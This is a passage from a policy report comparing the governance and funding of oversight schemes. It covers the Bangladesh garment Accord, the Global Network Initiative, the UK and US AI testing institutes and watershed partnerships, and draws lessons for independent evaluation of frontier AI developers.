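Some North American companies, led by Walmart and Gap, refused to sign the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. It also ran for five years, with brands paying for inspections according to how much they bought. But unions had no seats on its board and no contract letting them take a brand to arbitration.

The Alliance covered roughly 700 factories. When it closed in December 2018, it reported that they had completed 93% of the required repairs, a rate at least as high as the Accord's. The two programs inspected different factories, so these rates don't show which worked better. They do suggest that unions' right to arbitration was not essential for getting the repairs done. Like the Accord, the Alliance required its members to stop buying from factories that refused to cooperate, so owners had much the same reason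 to fear losing a buyer such as Walmart whether or not unions could take that buyer to arbitration.

The difference mattered more afterwards. The Alliance's members could close it on schedule and act separately, and some of them set up a smaller successor called Nirapon. The Accord's unions had recently won settlements and had a role in the negotiations when the contract came up for renewal.

### Factory owners gain a third of the votes

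The contract bound brands and unions but not the government of Bangladesh, which could stop the engineers from working there. Factory owners who had lost customers under the Accord went to court in 2018, and the government threatened to shut the programme down. This account comes from *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo by Clean Clothes Campaign and two other campaign groups.

In May 2019 the Accord's steering committee gave way and signed a memorandum with the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), the main association of factory owners, agreeing to hand over its work in Bangladesh. The Ready-Made Garment Sustainability Council (RSC) took over in June 2020. Factory owners, brands and unions have equal shares of the votes on its board, so the unions' share fell from a half to a third.

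The brands' obligations nearly lapsed in May 2021, when the Accord's second agreement, which over 190 brands had signed, was due to end. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months* reported that unions feared the RSC would not hold individual brands to binding obligations. The parties extended the agreement while they negotiated. In August they announced the International Accord, which was legally binding on brands for 26 months, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety* (2021). According to IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* (2023), its successor of November 2023 runs for three years and then renews automatically for three more. A separate agreement under it covers Bangladesh.

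Unions can therefore still hold brands to a contract, but the RSC, which factory owners help to govern, does the inspecting. The link between the contract and the RSC is disputed. In the International Accord's *Steering Committee Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2025), a representative of the brands argued that the Accord and the RSC had no legal relationship. The Accord's executive director, Joris Oldenziel, replied that they had a cooperation and financing agreement. A union representative, Atle Høie, said that if the RSC didn't implement the agreement, the Accord would have to force a change or withdraw its support. Withdrawing would leave the brands without inspectors in Bangladesh, so it is hard to use as a threat.

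### Fewer factories lose their customers

Clean Clothes Campaign and its co-authors counted how often the RSC used its strongest measures:

| Year | Factories sent a formal warning | Factories cut off from Accord brands |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not given | 24 |
| 2022 | 99 | 17 |
| 2023 | 32 | 12 |
| 2024, to October | 18 | 5 |

Fewer factories may have deserved punishment by 2024, after a decade of repairs. The campaign groups also have an interest in the argument, because two of them are observers at the Accord and all three want unions to hold at least half the votes at the RSC. But the board had also changed the rules. A factory that had received a formal warning could now get extra time for showing "willingness/cooperativeness", or for having fixed 90% of the problems initially found. A factory could reach 90% and still lack a fire alarm. According to the RSC's own minutes from March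 2023, "it is much easier for the factories to get de-escalated now".

The 2019 memorandum also weakened the penalty. Brands would no longer immediately drop an owner's other factories. In return, the owners' associations promised to withdraw the offending factory's customs permit within four weeks, which was supposed to stop it from exporting to anyone. If the associations missed the deadline, the brands would have to drop the owner's other factories.

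The associations missed the deadline for every factory cut off before June 2023, taking more than 13 months on average. The RSC never made brands drop the other factories. At least 44 of the factories it had cut off by October 2024 were still exporting more than 60 days later, and at least 13 of them were supplying Accord brands. The campaigners took these results partly from customs records, and a general improvement in safety can't explain them.

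Boilers are a more encouraging case, though progress took years. The Accord decided in June 2019 to add them to its inspections, but factories refused to cooperate and the brands didn't insist. By December 2024, the RSC had not completed the inspections at 1,211 of 1,476 factories. The next month, a boiler that the RSC had never reported inspecting exploded at a factory in the programme and injured at least 30 people.

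Campaigners and Bangladeshi unions had meanwhile pressed the board into hiring 27 more engineers. According to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), the RSC had inspected boilers at 1,302 of 1,387 factories by June 2026. The engineers found critical defects in 641 boilers, about a fifth of those they inspected. About half of these now have verified repairs, and the rest are shut down, some permanently. The campaigners had no vote on the RSC's board, but they could collect evidence and keep raising it.

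### Record membership and lower fees

Judged by membership, few private safety schemes have lasted as well as the International Accord. In September 2026 it announced that a record 300 brands had signed its framework agreement. They buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan. The Bangladesh programme covered 246 brands and 1,759 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*.

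Many factories are still not fully repaired. The RMG Sustainability Council had recorded 156,325 problems by the end of June 2026, apart from those with boilers, and had verified repairs for 81% of them. That leaves almost 30,000. Factories said that roughly 11,000 of these were ready for an engineer to check. (The RSC changed its method of calculating progress in January 2026, so the 81% can't be compared with the Accord's earlier figures.)

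Christina Hajagos-Clausen of IndustriALL had asked for the Accord's surplus from Bangladesh to go towards clearing this backlog. At the same meeting in September 2025, the steering committee agreed in principle to halve the brands' fees for Bangladesh in 2026, after a 25% discount the year before, and asked for a budget that included more follow-up inspections. Factory owners now share the RSC's costs and the Accord had money left over, so the lower fees don't necessarily mean that brands cared less. Factory owners thought the RSC already had enough engineers, and one brand representative wanted to ask the RSC's managing director where the bottleneck was.

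Sharing the costs reduces independence, however. According to the International Accord minutes, money collected from suppliers goes into an account that RSC management and the BGMEA must both sign for before any of it can be spent. The BGMEA, which represents the inspected companies, can therefore hold up part of the funding.

Oldenziel warned the committee that deep fee cuts would be hard to reverse and could give brands a reason to oppose wider protection for workers. The complaints service had handled more than 4,000 complaints about health and safety. In November the Accord announced that the service would also cover wages, contracts and other subjects, according to the International Accord's *Statement* (2025). The next day, The Daily Star's *RMG Sustainability Council Bangladesh* (2025) reported that the BGMEA had told its members not to answer a letter from the RSC. According to the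 RMG Sustainability Council's *Minutes of Meeting RSC Board of Directors (BoD) Meeting* (2026), the RSC's board decided in December to wait for a phased plan, citing staff, budget and overlap with brands' own systems; by February the expansion was on hold.

The agreement for Bangladesh ends on 31 December 2026. In April, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a renewal, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026). TexTalks reported that they were still preparing in September, when membership reached 300. The framework agreement continues automatically, but without a new country agreement it would no longer contain specific duties for Bangladesh, where it began.

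Brands can also refuse to sign a new agreement. IndustriALL reported that when the programme in Pakistan came up for renewal, more than 100 brands signed again, but four, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, said they would not. LPP had earlier asked the Accord for a 70% cut in its fee, and the committee had refused. The contract prevents free-riding only until it expires, after which a brand that leaves can keep buying from factories that other brands paid to inspect.

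### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) began with Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them jail a journalist, Shi Tao, and American politicians were asking what the companies would do to prevent another case like it. GNI's member companies promise to protect free expression and privacy when a government orders them to remove material or hand over users' data. Companies hold half the seats on its board, and human-rights groups, academics and investors share the other half.

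Companies pay membership fees that rise with their revenue, and these fees have been GNI's main regular income. Other members pay much less. Every two or three years, each company chooses an assessor from a list GNI has approved, and pays it directly. The assessor interviews staff, reads internal policies and studies how the company handled several government demands. But the company can withhold trade secrets, legal advice and anything the law requires it to keep secret.

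The board reads the assessor's report and decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow GNI's principles and is improving over time. The public sees only a summary of each round of assessments, not the assessors' full reports. In the first three rounds GNI assessed three, five and eleven companies, and the board approved all of them. They may all have deserved approval, but good faith is an easy standard to meet, and a company could meet it while making a serious mistake in a particular country.

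| | Accord, 2013–18 | RSC, since 2020 | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it checks | Garment factories | Garment factories | Its own member companies |
| Who pays | Brands | Brands and factory owners | The companies it checks |
| Outsiders' votes | Half (unions) | A third (unions) | Half (human-rights groups, academics, investors) |
| Who picks the inspector | The Accord | The RSC | The company, from an approved list |
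| Strongest penalty | All Accord brands stop buying | The same, but with more extra time | Loss of membership |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, helped found GNI but left in October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden revealed how much data America's National Security Agency was getting from technology companies. EFF said in its resignation letter that it could no longer take part without knowing what compromises the government might be forcing on companies. It also doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover them.

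EFF was objecting to American secrecy law more than to the assessors. Even a company that wanted to be honest might have been unable to tell GNI about an order. An assessor could therefore approve a company's handling of demands without seeing the most important ones. EFF had lent GNI credibility with people who distrusted the companies, and it evidently decided it was no longer getting enough information in return.

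GNI continued to grow. Facebook had joined in May 2013, and seven telecoms operators and equipment makers, including Vodafone, Orange and Nokia, followed in 2017. They brought in more fees and extended GNI's rules to companies that run phone networks, which governments can order to be shut down. But assessors still had no way to see secret orders, a problem EFF had pointed out.

AI evaluators could run into the same problem. Governments buy frontier models for military and intelligence work, and a developer may be forbidden to discuss that use. An evaluator with an employee's access to everything else could then truthfully report that it had found no dangerous use, even if there was some in the work it couldn't see.

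### Who pays for outsiders' time

Company representatives on committees like these attend as part of their paid jobs. Unions can pay their representatives from members' dues. Campaign groups and academics mostly have to find outside funding, usually from donors.

The International Accord's minutes record a small example of a watchdog and the scheme it watches seeking money from the same donor. The Accord was considering a research grant from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, with the engineering firm Arup as its partner. Ineke Zeldenrust of the Clean Clothes Campaign, who observes the Accord's meetings, told the committee that her organisation was applying to the same foundation. She was right to disclose it. But a group that depends on the same donors as the scheme it watches has something to lose if it embarrasses that scheme, and the two may also compete for the same grant.

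Attending meetings is fairly cheap, and a developer with thousands of staff would hardly notice the cost, but it is a larger burden for a small civil-society group. Suppose an AI oversight forum meets four times a year for two days, and each meeting takes another nine days of reading and follow-up. A delegate would spend 44 days a year on it, a fifth of a working year. If employing the delegate costs $150,000 a year, taking part costs $30,000, and five civil-society groups would need $150,000 in total. A group with five employees would be giving up 4% of its working time.

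Research costs more. The campaigners' memo on the RSC drew on research done over two years, including trade data work that the RSC had not done for them. Giving each of the five groups one full-time researcher would add $750,000 a year, bringing the total to $900,000, less than 4% of the $24 million that six AAL-3 audits might cost.

If nobody pays for their participation, civil-society groups will probably keep their seats for a while but do less with them. They will send whoever is free, prepare little and rely on the companies' account of what happened. The groups that can still afford to do more will tend to be the largest, or those that already take money from the industry. The forum's membership would look just as balanced, and companies could still point to the groups' names on its website.

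Companies could pay for the time civil-society groups spend on oversight, but a group shouldn't have to ask them for each grant. A fixed share of a pooled fund, promised for several years and divided by the civil-society members, would make it harder for companies to punish a critic. The members would also need a right to see the evidence, since EFF left the Global Network Initiative even though it had a seat and enough money to use it.

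### Could a contract do the same for AI?

The Accord's penalties worked because they came from customers. In a similar agreement for AI, banks, hospitals and other large buyers might pay for evaluators and promise to stop buying from any developer that blocked a report or refused to fix a serious danger. If these buyers provided 10% of Anthropic's revenue, they could threaten to withhold about $6.5 billion a year at the revenue rate Reuters reported in August, far more than any evaluator's fee.

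But a brand that dropped one Bangladeshi factory could choose among hundreds of others, while a bank that has built its software around one frontier model has only a few alternatives, and switching might take months. Some of the largest resellers of AI models have also invested in the developers. Buyers would therefore be slow to drop a developer, and developers would know it. A smaller penalty, such as withholding part of each payment until the developer fixed the problem, would be easier to use.

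Developers could instead sign a contract directly with evaluators and civil-society groups. An arbitrator could read the unredacted report in confidence and order the developer to restore a redacted passage, whereas METR can only object publicly to Anthropic's redactions. Courts in most countries could enforce the arbitrator's decision, and the state would only have to provide the courts it already pays for.

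Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to accept this kind of agreement while they can offer access on their own terms. The brands signed in 2013 because more than a thousand people had just died making clothes for Western shops, and campaigners could name the companies whose labels were found in the rubble. Even then, the contract lasted only five years before the parties had to negotiate again. Developers would be easiest to persuade after a serious accident, so it would help if evaluators and civil-society groups had a draft ready that runs for many years and sets out what happens to access, money and unfinished fixes if a company doesn't renew.

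## The British and American AI institutes: how reliable public funding has been

Britain and the United States have used taxes to fund the testing of frontier AI since 2023, whereas the brands in Bangladesh and the members of the GNI paid for their own oversight. Britain's institute has had a fairly steady income and has a budget planned to 2030. The American institute has kept its small budget but lost its directors and much of its original purpose, and by late 2026 it had stopped publishing its research.

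### Britain: a budget planned to 2030

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The government promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it needed the money. Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024 and kept the institute.

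In February 2025 the Labour government renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to focus on serious security risks, such as AI-assisted weapons and crime, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech. The science and technology department (DSIT), which runs the institute, called this a "reset". In the same announcement, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would continue to work closely with the institute.

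The government's June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This is £60 million a year for four years, down from £66 million in 2025–26 (DSIT 2025). DSIT said the money would "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 will buy about 16% less than the £66 million did, while stronger models make testing more expensive.

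The government then changed course and in October 2026 promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget confirmed this money and added £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The Treasury's announcement doesn't give a period for the £120 million. If it were spread over three years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year.

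These sums are plans, and DSIT warns that its actual spending may differ. It can also move money away from a programme that underspends. The institute is a directorate of the department and has no statute of its own, so a minister could shrink it without new legislation. Even so, Britain's funding has been fairly reliable so far. The institute has survived a change of government, and ministers reversed a gradual squeeze on its budget after a year.

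### The United States: a small budget and frequent changes

The American body began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that President Trump had ordered agencies to use that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence". After the order, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

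Its purpose changed too. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of work for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing models for dangerous abilities could come under secure deployment, but NIST didn't list it separately.

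The president requests money for the centre, Congress votes on it, and the executive branch then approves a plan for spending it. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, NIST (2025) requested no increase for any of its programmes. Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, but for the centre it specified "up to $10,000,000" (quoted by Federal Budget IQ), which is a maximum with no guaranteed minimum. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan in late March, almost halfway through the fiscal year.

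| Period | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–25 | £100 million announced at launch | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, and probably about the same for 2025 |
| 2025–26 | £66 million planned | Up to $10 million approved |
| 2026–27 | £60 million planned | $28 million requested |
| 2027–30 | £60 million a year planned | No plan |
| Extra money | £120 million announced in October 2026, period not stated | None |

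For fiscal 2027, the administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million and add 34 AI positions at NIST, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* (2026). AI is the only programme that would receive an increase. The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, although two thirds of the cut comes from one-off projects that Congress had added. Some House members also asked for more money for the centre in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

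None of this had visibly reached the centre by November, when Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's roughly $80 million. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, and Coefficient's October grant to Epoch AI was more than twice the centre's yearly allocation. The British institute's budget is still much larger than that of any of these charities. Donors could therefore replace the American centre's funding fairly easily but would struggle to replace the British institute's.

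The centre's leadership has been far less stable than its budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

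In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which repeated a report by The Information. Associated Press later heard from two former officials that the centre's staff had been told to report there informally. The sources are all anonymous, but they agree that the centre was being brought closer to the White House. Some observers told Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Others feared that officials might soften its findings to please the industry.

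Public support for the American centre has therefore been unreliable, even though its funding has stayed at about the same small sum throughout. The government withdrew the centre's permanent director and, most importantly for outsiders, its published results, so the centre's checks have not proved durable.

That could change again. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and have promised more oversight of AI companies. They can increase the centre's budget and question its officials, but the president's appointees will still run it.

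### Testing by agreement

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. Britain has relied on voluntary access since leading developers agreed to government testing at its AI summit in November 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements giving the American institute access to new models before and after release. The two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024.

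A June 2026 executive order kept the American system voluntary. It told agencies to develop a framework for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Thirty days would just cover the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs, but that is the maximum, and a developer could offer much less.

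| Arrangement | What the outsiders provide | What the government provides | What can end or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by either institute | Models before release; technical help | Specialist testers; knowledge of security threats | A company withholds its next model; a government cuts staff or stops publishing |
| American consortium | Members' staff time and expertise | A forum; official guidance | Members leave; NIST changes the terms |
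| Scale AI | Tests and people to run them | Joint work on methods; official approval | Developers decline the test or keep the result private |

The American consortium began in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups, which helped the institute develop guidance. Members contributed staff time as in-kind support, so a small office could draw on far more experts than it could employ. But this contribution didn't give them much control. In March 2025, a new version of their agreement with NIST omitted the earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness.

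FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes another way to test models on a small budget. In February 2025 the institute chose Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data for AI, as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. The two would develop tests together, and developers of any size could have Scale run them. Scale AI argued in its announcement that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing systems, which would be slow and expensive.

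The arrangement provided little independence. Developers could choose whether to take the tests and whether to share the results with the government, so they could keep bad results private. Scale mentioned tests of maths, reasoning and coding, which are more relevant to customers than to people concerned about biological weapons. Scale also sold data to companies whose models it might test. In June 2025 Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. A government that authorises a private evaluator evidently needs a rule for what happens when a developer buys a stake in the evaluator.

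### How public money reaches private evaluators

Public money reaches independent evaluators, but mostly in small amounts. Besides helping to fund METR, the British institute has run a £5 million programme of grants of up to £200,000 each for outside research on AI security, according to the UK government. That is enough for at least 25 projects, but even the largest grant (roughly $265,000) would not cover the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates. Like the AI Safety Fund's money, these grants don't pay for yearly checks.

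The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, pays evaluators for their expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in six lots. Five covered particular kinds of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the sixth was for software to test AI agents. METR has a small contract with the office, which gives it a customer that isn't a developer. But the office chooses the questions and can decline to renew such contracts.

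AI companies can also support government bodies. The Treasury's package of October 2026 includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from the AI Security Institute, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for their models. At list price, the companies may contribute twice as much as the taxpayer. The conflict of interest is milder than it would be at the institute, because the lab's main job isn't to evaluate these companies. But the credits still give one part of the British government a reason to stay on good terms with companies that another part tests.

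### The case for testing by the state itself

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Public vs Private Bodies* that governments shouldn't leave the most important tests to private evaluators. They compared nine systems of oversight, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. These ranged from aircraft safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants to radio equipment and company accounts.

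For each one they asked who wrote the tests, who collected the evidence and who judged it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work themselves under four conditions:

- the risks were poorly understood
- failure could badly hurt people outside the industry
- checking a company's claims was expensive
- the evidence was too sensitive to share widely

American officials are heavily involved in all three stages for aircraft. For radio equipment, where a fault does less harm and tests are standardised, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while officials check the auditors.

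Frontier AI may meet all four conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing for critical risks, especially when the tests need access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information. Government-appointed specialists could work alongside officials. Under public supervision, private firms could check companies' management, most of their security, and their models' scores on standard tests.

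The estimate of how many officials this would take scales the public workforce in other industries to the size of the American generative AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. It excludes the regime for government contractors' cybersecurity, one of the nine, and the European one.

| Regime | Public staff involved in auditing | Adjusted to the size of the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
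| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio equipment | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remained as risky and concentrated as the industries at the top of the table. They also expect testing for a single threat to require up to a dozen people. Separate teams of 12 for four threats at each of six developers would total 288 people.

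Stein and colleagues call their numbers rough first approximations, but the method deserves even less confidence than that. It scales 40 nuclear specialists up to as many as 2,000. The reported revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone is now more than five times the study's $25 billion figure, but that doesn't mean testing needs five times as many people. The figure for company accounts can hardly include the PCAOB, which employs more than 800. More fundamentally, the study describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure whether the arrangement works. Nuclear plants might be just as safe with more private inspectors.

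The argument about sensitive evidence is stronger than the staffing estimate because it doesn't depend on the nine cases. If a test requires secret information, someone legally allowed to see that information has to take part.

### Pay, hiring and political direction

By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff, close to the lower staffing estimates. The American centre is much further below them. NIST had 93 positions for all of its AI work in fiscal 2026, on a budget of $56 million. The centre received $11 million of that budget, and if its share of the positions was the same, it had about 18. The 34 extra positions in the 2027 request would bring it to roughly 50.

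Money alone wouldn't fill those jobs quickly. NIST expected the 34 new positions to provide only 25 years of full-time work in their first year. In 2025 the wider programme that covers AI, quantum technology and biotechnology had 385 positions but got 319 years of full-time work out of them. (A federal hiring freeze probably explains part of that gap.)

Low public pay makes hiring harder. Ordinary US federal salaries stop at just under $200,000, less than METR's best-paid staff earned in 2024 and far below what developers offer. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms that a public body could call on when it had more models to test. This would avoid the pay scales, but the experts might also be working for the developers, so the public body would have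 to check for conflicts of interest each time.

Staff shortages could matter even more under a compulsory system. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in November 2026 that would make developers give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

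Political direction is the most serious objection to relying on a public body. A government office can't replace its funder, as a private evaluator can try to do when it loses a donor. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told Associated Press that the administration was treating AI safety as a national security matter and giving less weight to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. In Britain, ministers changed the institute's remit, and it now works on narrower questions than it did at first.

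Charging the industry would solve only part of the funding problem. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. At NIST's requested rate of about $470,000 for each new position, 300 staff would cost roughly $142 million a year, which the $200 million levy discussed earlier could cover. But the SEC replaced almost the entire board of the PCAOB even though the PCAOB has its own levy.

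### What private money cannot replace

The clearest reason for a public role is that some tests require classified knowledge of threats. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know which answers are correct, and American law keeps many of them secret. For this reason, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, to test its Claude models. A donor could pay for a secure laboratory and its staff, but only the government could give the staff clearances and the information they need. Gottheimer said in November that outside testing organisations had neither the clearances nor the capacity to replace government reviews.

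Governments also know things about attackers that no charity can find out, such as which groups are trying to make a pathogen or break into a power grid. This helps testers decide which abilities to look for first. Only a government can require access by law or stop a release, although neither the British nor the American institute has that power today.

Most other evaluation doesn't require classified information. METR's measurements of autonomy, reviews of a company's safety plan and tests for deception could continue without a public institute if developers granted access. Keeping this work outside government is also useful because government results may be classified, and officials can suppress those that aren't.

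The work that only government can do could therefore be fairly small. Twenty specialists with security clearances would cost about $9.4 million a year at NIST's rate. That is less than the American centre already receives, so Congress could pay for them out of the present budget. It would be harder to guarantee that they could report a dangerous model to Congress or the public against the White House's wishes.

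## Watershed partnerships and EPA Performance Track: what happens when grants or political support end

Most shared oversight gets far less public support than the British AI institute does, often a modest grant or a small office that brings companies and outsiders together. In watershed partnerships, for example, farmers, companies, environmental groups and public agencies jointly look after a river basin or a bay, and many of these partnerships rely on grants. Performance Track, run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), rewarded companies that promised to do more for the environment than the law required. The EPA halted it less than two months after a new president took office.

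### What makes cooperation work

Watershed partnerships are among the most studied forms of collaborative governance, in which public bodies, companies and civil groups make decisions together in a standing forum. *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (Ansell and Gash, 2008) reviewed 137 cases and concluded that success depends on the participants' history of conflict or cooperation, what they gain by taking part, how unequal they are in power and resources, leadership, and the forum's rules. Early "small wins" can build trust, which makes the next agreement easier.

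Ansell and Gash planned a statistical analysis, but the case studies used different terms and left out too much information. They built a model from some of the cases instead and refined it against others, so the conditions they identify are informed judgements rather than measured effects.

In *Integrative Framework for Collaborative Governance*, Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh (2012) combined this and other research into one framework. They argue that cooperation needs open discussion, shared motivation and the capacity to act together, which includes money and staff. They expect a partnership to last longer if it adapts to the results of its work.

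Evaluators working inside AI developers start badly on at least one of these conditions, equality of power, because the developer controls their access.

### Money and watershed partnerships

*Making Watershed Partnerships Work* (Leach and Pelkey, 2001) reviewed 37 studies and sorted their 210 "lessons learned" into 28 themes. Adequate funding was the most common theme, appearing in 62% of the studies, followed by effective leadership and management (59%) and trust (43%). Funding came first by only one study, however, since 62% of 37 is about 23 and 59% is about 22. The count also shows only how often researchers mentioned money, not how many partnerships failed for lack of it, and people in almost any organisation will say that more money would help.

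Administrative costs seem especially hard to cover. According to a study summarised in WRRI's *Watershed Groups Literature Review* (2020), Oregon could not afford them for all its watershed councils. The study recommended regional councils that would set policy and compete for grants, while local groups under them organised projects. This would reduce administrative costs, but local groups would then depend on the regional councils for funding.

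The Bonneville Environmental Foundation, which has spent more than ten years trying to improve river restoration, describes similar problems in Resilience's *Are We Doing Our Best To Restore Watersheds?* Many local groups have tiny budgets, don't know next year's funding and keep losing staff. But the foundation also concluded that money and capacity weren't the only problems.

### How long partnerships last

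Few researchers have followed partnerships for long enough to count how many survive. Ulibarri, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *How does collaborative governance evolve?*, compared 21 cases from North America, Europe and Australia. Twelve concerned the environment, and most of the rest dealt with social or employment policy. The median partnership had lasted at least 13.2 years. (The true figure is higher, because the researchers treated partnerships that were still running as if they had ended in March 2019.)

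| What happened | Number of partnerships |
|---|---|
| Stayed stable and useful | 8 |
| Kept going but slowly became less useful | 7 |
| Declined quickly, then found the resources to survive | 1 |
| Finished their work and closed | 3 |
| Closed after a change of political party | 1 |
| Never got properly started | 1 |

Only two of the 21 ended in clear failure. Half of the 16 long-running partnerships among them had become less useful, which a study that counted only closures would have missed.

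The cases probably also did better than partnerships in general. Researchers volunteered them for a database, often after publishing work on them, and Ulibarri and colleagues kept those with good data over an extended period. Researchers rarely study a partnership that collapses in its first year. If 100 partnerships started, 40 closed within two years and another 20 closed by the tenth year, the ten-year failure rate would be 60%. A researcher who studied only the 60 that survived the first two years would find 20 closures, or 33%. Ulibarri and colleagues warn that their sample is not representative.

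Results improved over time in the 10 partnerships that participants had started themselves, but declined towards the end in the 11 that began because of a government order or an offer of government money. People may be more committed to a partnership they started, but they may also be more likely to start one when the problem is fairly easy to solve.

The stable partnerships scored highest on accountability, meaning that they set clear goals and checked whether they were meeting them. This only weakly supports the case for regular outside checks, because the same person usually rated a partnership's accountability and its results, and someone who admired the partnership may have rated both too highly.

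Even deciding whether a partnership has survived can be difficult. *Sustaining the useful life of network governance* (Imperial and colleagues, 2016) uses the Chicago Wilderness Alliance to illustrate a four-stage life cycle in which a stable partnership eventually has to reorganise or decline. *Life-Cycles and Developmental Processes in Watershed Partnerships* (Imperial, 2021) cites earlier research showing that partnerships can go dormant and return under new names with partly new members. Researchers might disagree about whether such a partnership survived or failed and started again.

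### Four bays that started with federal money

Four of the 21 partnerships (Narragansett Bay, Tillamook Bay, Tampa Bay and Inland Bays) began with planning money from EPA's National Estuary Program. As a condition of the money, each partnership had to set up a particular kind of committee, decide by consensus and write a comprehensive plan.

Partnerships needed a different organisation to carry out a plan than to write one. Inland Bays created a new structure to oversee the work, and Tampa Bay's members signed a binding agreement. The Narragansett Bay and Tillamook Bay partnerships reorganised only after declining rapidly, and Narragansett Bay then found enough resources to continue. The grants could start a partnership, but they didn't ensure it would stay useful once the plan was written.

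When a partnership loses a grant, its monitoring is easy to cut. Suppose it spends $300,000 a year: $100,000 on a coordinator, $120,000 on restoration projects and $80,000 on water testing. It then loses $80,000. Without the coordinator the meetings would stop, and donors may have restricted the project money to particular streams. Cutting the tests would balance the budget, and few people would notice for a year or two. The partnership would still exist, but without the monitoring that matters for oversight.

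In the ratings collected by Ulibarri and colleagues, monitoring of goals kept improving on average until the end of the period studied, while other aspects of accountability slipped. This is somewhat reassuring, but the average covers partnerships both with and without secure funding.

### Volunteers who test the water

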